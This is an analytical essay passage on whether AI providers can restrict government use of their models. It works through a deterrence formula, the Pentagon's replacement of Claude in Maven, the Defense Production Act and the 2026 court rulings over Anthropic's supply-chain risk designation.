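In these cases, the company's home government consented to the enforcement or was indifferent to it. The US government did not publicly object when Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit, and Israel did not force Paragon to keep serving Italy. Saudi Arabia, an NSO customer that the Israeli government did care about, reportedly regained access to Pegasus. The US government may well be just as indifferent when an American AI company wants to restrict a foreign ministry, but OpenAI can't count on that indifference when the customer is the Pentagon.

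## What a government loses when access ends

When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, the unit had already moved its recordings and could buy cloud services elsewhere. The loss apparently wasn't enough to make it stop. The dependence premise holds only if the customer loses more from a cut-off than it gains from the forbidden use.

### A condition for deterrence

A threat to end a service deters a government roughly when

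*p* × *q* × *L* × *T* > *B*

- *p* is the chance that the provider sees the breach.
- *q* is the chance that the provider then ends the service.
- *L* is what the government loses each month, compared with using the next-best supplier it can turn to.
- *T* is the number of months it needs to replace the service.
- *B* is the value of the forbidden use to the government.

This expands the earlier condition, *p* × *L* > *G*. It splits *p* into the chance that the provider sees a breach and the chance that it then acts, and *L* into the size of the loss and how long it lasts. All five terms are the government's estimates, because the government decides whether to take the risk. The numbers below are invented.

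| Case | *p* | *q* | *L* | *T* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow replacement | 0.5 | 0.4 | $50 million | 6 months | $60 million |
| Quick replacement | 0.5 | 0.4 | $50 million | 1 month | $10 million |
| Hesitant provider | 0.5 | 0.05 | $50 million | 6 months | $7.5 million |
| Wartime | 0.5 | 0.1 | $100 million | 6 months | $30 million |

Suppose a ministry values a forbidden surveillance programme at $40 million. The threat of losing access would deter it in the first case but not in the other three. Being able to switch suppliers in one month instead of six reduces the threat by five sixths, even if the ministry hides nothing from the provider. In the wartime case, the ministry needs the model twice as much, but the threat is half as strong as in peacetime because the provider is much less willing to switch the model off while soldiers depend on it.

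The formula leaves out several factors. Commanders don't put a monthly price on a late missile warning, and a government that expects a cut-off to cause deaths may treat the loss as unlimited. It may also see the value of the forbidden use as unlimited. The formula omits the damage to the reputation of a state caught breaking its word, or of a company caught ignoring the breach. It counts losses only until the replacement works, although a smaller loss continues if the old supplier's model was better. It also assumes that the whole government shares the same gains and losses, when the benefit goes to the office that runs the surveillance programme and thousands of logistics officers who have never heard of the programme would lose the service.

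### How much the Pentagon relied on Claude

The best evidence on *L* comes from the US military's use of Claude. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic reportedly asked Palantir whether its model had played a part. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, took the question as a sign that the military might lose access. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael says he told Hegseth, and that the department's leaders then realised how much they depended on one software company "without another alternative".

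Much of that dependence ran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding targets and matching them with weapons. Claude had powered all of Maven's language-model features up to then, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If that number doubles every six months, as Palantir claims, it would be about 80,000 a year later. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. By then, most parts of the military were using Claude and Maven daily, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

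An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from object-recognition software. If the two gains multiply, removing Claude without replacing it would reduce targeting from fifty times its pre-Maven speed to ten times.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on to Maven, "not a necessary component". According to the article, the parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model, and Claude mainly helps people operate the other modules. Tillipman, citing the Washington Post, describes Claude as generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign, which would be a more central role. The dates of Maven's most famous result, in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003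 invasion of Iraq, partly support Defense One's account. That result comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks.

Nobody has published an estimate of *L* in dollars. The $50 million in the example is about what the Pentagon would lose if each of 80,000 users wasted half an hour every working day, at $60 an hour. Half an hour seems plausible for people who have to go back to older tools. Some staff were already searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026). But half an hour seems high for people who switch to another company's model, and *L* is supposed to measure the gap to the next-best supplier.

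Opinions on that gap changed quickly. In February a senior official told Axios that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). In March, insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) thought ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close to Claude for warfare. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had a motive to say this because he had led the fight with Anthropic, but the models had also changed in six months. If he was right, *L* had fallen below zero, meaning the Pentagon was better off without Claude.

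### Seven months to replace it

In March 2026, estimates of *T* ranged from minutes to a year and a half, largely because people were describing different tasks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that installing another model is simple. Getting permission to use it is harder. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in the same article that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months, and the chief executive of a security contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven because many of its prompts and automated workflows had been written with Anthropic's coding tool.

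The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start the transition for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some users could leave sooner. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

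By 10 September, Michael said the move was about 90% complete, with the rest due by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago". That makes *T* about seven months for the whole department and probably no more than four or five for Maven. Both are well short of the contractor's 12 to 18 months, so a determined government can evidently speed up its own approvals. The delay would still have mattered if the service had stopped on the first day.

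But the government ended the relationship itself, on a six-month timetable, and kept using Claude in the war with Iran while it prepared the replacement. A government with notice of a cut-off loses the service only for the months by which *T* exceeds the notice. If *T* is seven months and the notice is six, that is one month. Most of the Pentagon's losses came from switching. It never had to fight without a language model, and no one knows how badly that would have gone.

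The users' behaviour suggests that they would have felt the loss. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still building workflows with it, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Kahn also expected that people who had learned where Claude goes wrong would keep checking for those mistakes after switching to a model that makes different ones, a risk that a count of lost hours would miss.

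### What the Pentagon gave up and why

The dispute is also evidence about *B*. Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions and the Pentagon would not sign with them in place, so detection played no part in the final negotiation. By choosing to lose Claude, the Pentagon showed that it valued freedom from the restrictions more than it feared having to replace the model.

Part of that value may have been the ability to analyze bulk data on Americans, such as location records and search histories. thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* quotes reporting by Ross Andersen that the talks failed over this use. The rest was probably the precedent, since Hegseth wanted no supplier to set limits on lawful use and a concession to Anthropic would have affected every later contract.

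The Pentagon had also reduced what it stood to lose before it made the choice. According to a New York Times report quoted in the same post, Michael had negotiated the framework of a deal with OpenAI before Anthropic's deadline passed. If no rival had been available, the department might have weighed the restrictions differently.

The Pentagon seems to have overestimated *q*. thezvi found that sources contradicted each other about whether Anthropic's question to Palantir was ever asked, but was very confident that Anthropic had never considered cancelling the contract. Losing the contract money alone would not have deterred Anthropic, since the contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4% of its $14 billion annual revenue at the time. But the insiders who spoke to Axios in March thought a lasting blacklist would cost the company tens of billions over the coming years. That sort of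 reaction gives a provider much more reason to hesitate than the loss of one customer does.

### Holding back the next version

A provider can also refuse to supply models it hasn't delivered yet, which may be a stronger threat than switching off a current one. This threat works even on networks the provider can't reach, as with Claude Gov. Nobody loses a tool in the middle of an operation, so executives have fewer qualms about carrying out the threat, which raises *q*. The loss also grows with time. A court hearing Anthropic's case remarked that the government cannot use models "trapped in amber", and Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release shows how much the department values the latest ones.

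METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that gives a sense of the pace. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. After *m* months, a frozen model is behind by a factor of

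2^(*m* / 3.6)

which is about 3 after six months and about 10 after a year.

The rate looks reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6. The individual horizons are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

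None of this measures military value. A horizon three times as long doesn't make a targeting cell three times as good, and it may make no difference to an analyst whose questions take 20 minutes each. METR's trend comes mostly from tasks where a computer can check the answer, but much of a headquarters' staff work requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 and 41 times too long.

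The customer may not be able to use the newest model's abilities. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent that works on its own. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents. A department in that position would gain more from better software around its current model than from a newer model. Offensive hacking is probably an exception, because a new model may find flaws that the last one missed, and a delay of a few months could then matter a great deal.

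### Models that anyone can download

The factor of 10 after a year applies only if the government keeps using the frozen model, which it has little reason to do. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the lag in time horizons were the same, an open-weight model would overtake the frozen one within that time. The government could then download the best open-weight model available, and its disadvantage would stay at a factor of between about 2.2 and 3.8 however long the provider withheld access.

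This sum doesn't include the drawbacks of downloading a model. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the Pentagon is unlikely to let one rank targets. The government also needs its own computers and people who can run them, and the model must pass security reviews. But no provider can see what the government does with the model or take it away. A ministry that keeps an open-weight model installed and approved has a fallback with a *T* of days.

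For a use that doesn't require the best model, such as sorting location records, *L* may be close to zero. The provider then has little leverage over some of the uses it most wants to prevent, and much more over difficult work it may not object to.

### Several suppliers and sovereign clouds

The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Claude by buying from other AI companies. "I need redundancy," Michael said in March, explaining why all the AI companies should get the same terms. In August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and combatant commanders had also started calling small defence AI companies.

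A ministry can switch models in about a week if both are already installed, approved and familiar to staff. Suppose *T* is a quarter of a month and the second model is good enough to reduce *L* to $10 million. With *p* and *q* unchanged, the expected loss is $500,000, compared with $60 million in the first example. The ministry has to pay for a second contract and build its workflows so that either model can run them. Palantir claims that its software works with any model, but removing Claude took months, which suggests that this was not yet true of everything built on that software.

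Governments outside the United States worry more about the US government cutting off their access than about an AI company enforcing its usage policy, but the same precautions help against both. One precaution is a sovereign cloud, a cloud service designed to run under one jurisdiction's laws and with staff from that jurisdiction, in some cases with no connection to the company that built it. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026 that it says can keep running if cut off from the rest of the world. Microsoft promised European customers in April 2025 that it would fight any order to suspend its cloud services there, and would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. Google's air-gapped product already runs without contacting Google.

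What a government loses after a dispute depends on where the model runs, which the word "sovereign" in a cloud contract doesn't specify. If the model's weights are stored inside the sovereign cloud, the government keeps the current version and loses only future ones. If the application sends each request to a provider's servers elsewhere, the sovereign cloud protects the government's files but not its access to the model.

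France has gone further by using a domestic provider. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the Paris company Mistral that lets the forces use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so France could keep running those whatever the company did. An American provider's threat to leave would have little effect on a French unit that already uses Mistral. But to the extent that Mistral's models are weaker than the best American ones, France bears that disadvantage even if no American provider ever cuts off access. It also depends on American chips.

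### Whether an announced threat wears out

To deter a government, a provider has to make its threat to end access known, which gives the government a chance to prepare. In the first example, the ministry values the forbidden programme at $40 million but expects to lose $60 million if it breaks the restriction, so it complies. A second supplier would reduce the expected loss to $500,000, so the ministry could spend up to $39.5 million on one and still break even. It would be willing to spend more if it valued the programme more highly.

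Something like this happened in 2026. Michael says that the department's leaders realized how dependent they were soon after the January raid. They had the outline of a deal with OpenAI by late February and had moved most classified work by September. Anthropic doesn't appear to have threatened anything. The leaders began looking for alternatives merely because they suspected it might, so Anthropic's leverage was probably greatest before anyone in the Pentagon had thought about it.

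This happens more slowly because redundancy costs money and takes attention, and officials who expect no trouble will put it off, as the Pentagon did for more than a year. A provider can also regain its leverage by releasing a much better model, which leaves the customer's second supplier behind again and raises *L*. But it has to keep releasing better models to keep that leverage. Michael remarked that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". If he is right, no provider's lead lasts long enough to restrain a government for the life of a contract.

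An early announcement is also useful because a ministry that knows it wants a forbidden use may go elsewhere before it builds anything on the model. The provider then has no leverage over that ministry, but it hasn't contributed to the use and won't have to cut the ministry off in a crisis.

### If providers shared the same limits

Having several suppliers protects a government only if at least one of them will allow a use that the others refuse. If OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all banned mass domestic surveillance and enforced the ban, switching between them would not help, and *L* and *T* would depend on what the government could download or build.

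The companies would have to act together, though, which is harder than agreeing on the wording. Suppose a ministry uses three suppliers, and each independently has a 40% chance of ending its service after a breach. The chance that all three do so is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. With the other numbers from the first example, the expected loss is $9.6 million. If the three had committed to leaving together, and there were a 40% chance that they would, the expected loss would again be $60 million.

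In February 2026, the industry was far from this. On the morning of Anthropic's deadline, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. By that night OpenAI had signed its own deal, which gave the Pentagon the substitute it needed. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Tillipman credits public pressure, including that letter, with the surveillance language that OpenAI added days later. The new language was somewhat better, but the pressure didn't stop any company from taking the work. Axios had already reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems.

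An explicit pact would also be legally risky, because an agreement among competitors not to deal with a customer can violate American antitrust law, and the government would be both the customer and the prosecutor. Each company could adopt the same limit independently, but then any of them could quietly drop it to win a contract, and Altman expected at least one to do so. A statute that set the limit for every supplier would solve that problem, but it would let the government write the rule. Under any agreement among the leading companies, the government would lose at most the difference between their models and the best one it was willing to download.

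## How a government can exclude or compel its provider

The resolve premise holds only if the provider can withstand the customer's retaliation for enforcing a restriction and nobody can force it to keep serving that customer. In February 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic with both exclusion and compulsion, and the lawsuits that followed made their dispute by far the best-documented one between an AI company and a government over limits on use.

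### From accepted limits to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to undisputed facts before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and made the July 2025 agreement with it.

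The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two restrictions at issue. From December until early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei's objections were partly technical. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and feared that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Amodei also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

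On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

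At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He warned the company to be helpful in those months or face "major civil and criminal consequences". A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation, barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

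Michael wrote his risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### Why the government made both threats

The two threats seem to contradict each other, because a government would exclude a supplier it considers dangerous but compel one it considers necessary. Judge Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Anthropic also pointed to the six months of continued service, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. During those months, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude itself while forbidding its contractors to do so.

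The contradiction is only partial, because a government can need a supplier this month and still think it unwise to rely on it for the next ten years. A phase-out is a sensible response in that case. Michael's email is harder to explain, since an official who suspects a company of planning sabotage does not normally try to sign a new contract with it two days later.

More likely, both threats were meant to get Anthropic to sign. The government could exclude Anthropic if it stayed and kept its limits, or compel it to stay if it tried to leave and take Claude away. A provider can enforce a restriction by withdrawing its service only if it is free to leave, and Trump's warning about the phase-out targeted that freedom.

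Anthropic estimated that the full set of retaliatory measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons.

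Suppose enforcing a restriction would cost a provider a $200 million contract, and the provider estimates a 30% chance that the government would also blacklist it, costing it another $3 billion. The expected cost is $1.1 billion, of which $900 million comes from the possible blacklisting. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might ignore a breach even if it could easily afford to lose the customer.

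Anthropic refused the government's terms even after Hegseth threatened it directly, so at least one company has had the resolve to refuse. Whether it could have withstood the full punishment is unknown, because on 26 March Judge Lin suspended the President's order, the ban on contractors and one of the two supply-chain designations. PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

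### What the Defense Production Act could force

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and must periodically renew most of it. Its central section lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them before its other work. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 such priority orders a year, most of which only put it ahead of other customers. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Hegseth wanted to use the act in a less routine way, to change the terms on which Anthropic sold its product.

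The government could most easily defend a demand for the same Claude Gov without the two restrictions. The restrictions were purely contractual, so Anthropic would not have to write any code. Government lawyers could rely on the Act's wording, which covers the "acceptance and performance" of contracts, and on a history of broad interpretation. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), for example, an appeals court held that the Act covered even informal requests to prioritize military orders during the Vietnam War.

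Anthropic could respond by citing the Commerce Department's regulations under the Act, which allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". It is debatable whether a usage policy counts as a term of sale. Anthropic had never sold the military a version without the two limits, but it had waived most of its other restrictions, which makes its terms look negotiable. The government would probably have the better case here, if only because the Commerce Department could rewrite the regulations.

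A government might order a company that runs its own filters, as OpenAI says it does, to switch one off. An engineer might be able to do this in minutes. The government would argue that the result is the same service with one part removed, and the company would reply that it sells only the filtered service. A judge could reasonably rule for either side.

An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing would be much harder to defend. The Defense Production Act's regulations also let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic does not supply a version of Claude without its trained limits. The government might cite March 2020, when Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so no court had to decide whether the Act could force an unwilling company to create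 a new product.

The closest dispute over software arose under another law. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI break into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that the government was conscripting its engineers, and that forcing it to write code would violate the First Amendment because code is speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before a higher court ruled. An AI company could make the same arguments against an order to retrain its model, though a judge might be less sympathetic if the company had already agreed to supply the software as a military tool.

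Forced retraining would also have a practical problem. The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might quietly put something harmful into a new version of Claude. It would have more reason to fear this if the engineers making that version were working under threat of prosecution.

Where the weights are stored affects how much the government needs those engineers. When the weights are on a classified network that other companies run, as Claude Gov's were, officials could perhaps get someone else to retrain the model, since this can take little data, though they would still need a legal right to alter it. If only the provider has the weights, the government needs the cooperation of the provider's staff, who can resign. OpenAI did not mention this advantage of cloud-only access. But it protects a model's training better than it protects a filter, which almost any engineer could remove.

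Hegseth did not invoke the Act, and no court has decided whether it can force an AI company to remove a restriction of any kind.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to two court cases. One statute, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, comes from a defence law that Congress drafted in 2010 over concerns about attacks through imported technology. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. A company can challenge a designation under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

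| Question | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the judges review? | The President's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252 | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What must that party be likely to do? | Sabotage or subvert a system covertly | Manipulate a product in a way that could deny its use, whatever the motive |
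| Did it matter that Anthropic could not reach deployed models? | Yes, because it refuted the main risk in Michael's memorandum | No, because Anthropic shapes each new version |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the Pentagon could act first and hear objections later |
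| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin thought section 3252 covered hidden attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would commit sabotage, and noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The procedure was also defective because the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and not from the under secretary for intelligence, as Pentagon rules required. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with the company.

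Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. It protected Anthropic from punishment beyond that, but gave the company no right to keep the Pentagon as a customer on Anthropic's terms.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), rejecting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no kill switch, but it decided through training how each new version of Claude would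 behave, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But they disagree about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it had refused an essential contract term.

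Some of this difference comes from what each court reviewed. The attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics were in the social media orders, which applied to agencies and contractors that had nothing to do with weapons. Retaliation is the most natural explanation for measures that broad. A refusal to sign could by itself explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems.

The D.C. Circuit's view weakens the claim that a provider can enforce restrictions more. A bar on punishing companies for speech would at least let a provider argue publicly for its limits. But if refusing a contract term is a lawful reason for exclusion, the government can exclude a provider for holding to those limits, even if the provider says nothing to the press and officials bear it no grudge.

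### Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate". The 2018 law uses it beside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which in her view shows that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. A company does not deceive anyone when it announces a restriction, puts it in the contract and follows it. She wrote that the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

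She also said that under the ruling, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI is an obvious candidate to replace it, and its contract, unlike Anthropic's, is supposed to give it working filters.

Her reading fits the law's purpose better, although the majority's fits some of the law's broad wording, particularly "any person". Under the majority's reading, almost any software supplier could qualify, because every supplier decides what its next version will do. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects on behalf of technology companies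 that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the court grants very few such petitions. Unless it grants this one, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems.

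### The military's case against a supplier's veto

Apart from any risk of sabotage, the government has a serious argument that use restrictions can be hard to interpret in combat. Suppose a ship's crew uses a model to help defend against small attack boats, and forty approach at night, some with people aboard. The system has to assign weapons faster than an officer can approve each shot. Somebody must decide whether this is the "lethal autonomous warfare" that the contract forbids. The captain can't consult a lawyer during the attack, and the people who wrote the clause in peacetime may never have imagined the situation.

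Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. But having to call the company during a battle is enough to worry a commander, even if the company would always grant the exception.

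Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to make these decisions. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and courts can stop some unlawful programmes, while a company's executives answer to its board. If every supplier added its own conditions, the military would have to plan around hundreds of private rules, any of which might change with a new chief executive. Axios reported that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

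AI makes the problem worse because nobody can fully inspect a large model the way an army can take apart a rifle, so the buyer has to rely more on the maker. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that Judge Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of essential technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer was speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and had also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case.

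Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that doesn't trust a model can decline to buy it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that he argued Hegseth had a legal duty to look for a measure less damaging than a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries. Anthropic also denied wanting a veto. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and had offered to help the Pentagon replace it. Anthropic would not sell Claude for two specific uses, but the military was free to pursue both with other tools.

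But Claude might remain in military systems even after the Pentagon stopped buying it directly, because hundreds of contractors build other companies' software into what they sell to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a reason for "making a clean break", but Judge Lin thought the ordinary rules on barring subcontractors could deal with the problem.

The government's argument strongly supports declining to buy a model with conditions attached, but only weakly supports stopping the Food and Drug Administration's contractor from using it. Declining to buy is still enough to defeat a provider's attempt to enforce a limit, because a government that doesn't renew its contract is free of the restriction, just as it would be if it blacklisted the company.

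### Control as a ground for exclusion

Anthropic won in California partly because it had so little power over Claude Gov. For the same reason, it had been able to enforce its two restrictions only through the contract. In Washington, its remaining power to train the next version was enough to make it a covered risk.

A provider with the control that OpenAI describes would be more exposed to designation under the 2018 law. If a classifier blocks a targeting request, the company has deliberately denied the Pentagon use of the product at that moment. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, that looks like a clearer example of manipulation than anything Anthropic did. Judge Lin and Judge Henderson would probably disagree, because the company announced the classifier in advance. Their views would not help OpenAI much unless the full D.C. Circuit changes the ruling, because that court hears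 challenges to designations under the law.

So the features that make a restriction enforceable can also justify excluding the provider. A hidden switch would not solve this problem, because both statutes plainly prohibit a company from secretly keeping the power to disable military software.

The 2018 law allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier but does not require it to. The secretary normally acts after a recommendation from senior officials and notice to the supplier, though under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an urgent national security interest can justify skipping those steps at first. A provider can therefore keep a visible filter for years if nobody in the department objects to it. The provider risks exclusion when the filter blocks something important, which is also when it needs the filter.

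A provider could make its control less threatening by sharing it. It might agree the filter's rules with the Pentagon in advance, promise not to tighten them alone, or accept a neutral referee for disputed cases. Officials would then have little reason to fear an unexpected refusal during a battle. The provider would give up some of the discretion that OpenAI advertised, and the government could still withdraw its consent. But a narrow filter the government has accepted in writing is probably more useful to the provider than "full discretion" it is afraid to use.

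### OpenAI's contract and the Mythos talks

On the day it excluded Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted a contract under which OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack. This suggests that officials did not consider every provider-run safeguard an intolerable risk.

The simplest explanation for why the Pentagon signed is that OpenAI conceded in its contract that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, whereas Hegseth had publicly complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. A department can more easily accept a filter that mostly enforces the government's own law than a supplier's separate rule. The Pentagon also badly needed a replacement that week. Or, since the section on oversight is secret, OpenAI's control may be weaker in practice than its announcement implied. Any of these would explain why the Pentagon signed, but none would guarantee that it would tolerate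 a filter that interfered with its operations.

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before announcing on 7 April that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity work. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. Judge Lin cited news reports indicating that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose designation of Anthropic under the 2018 law was still in force. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

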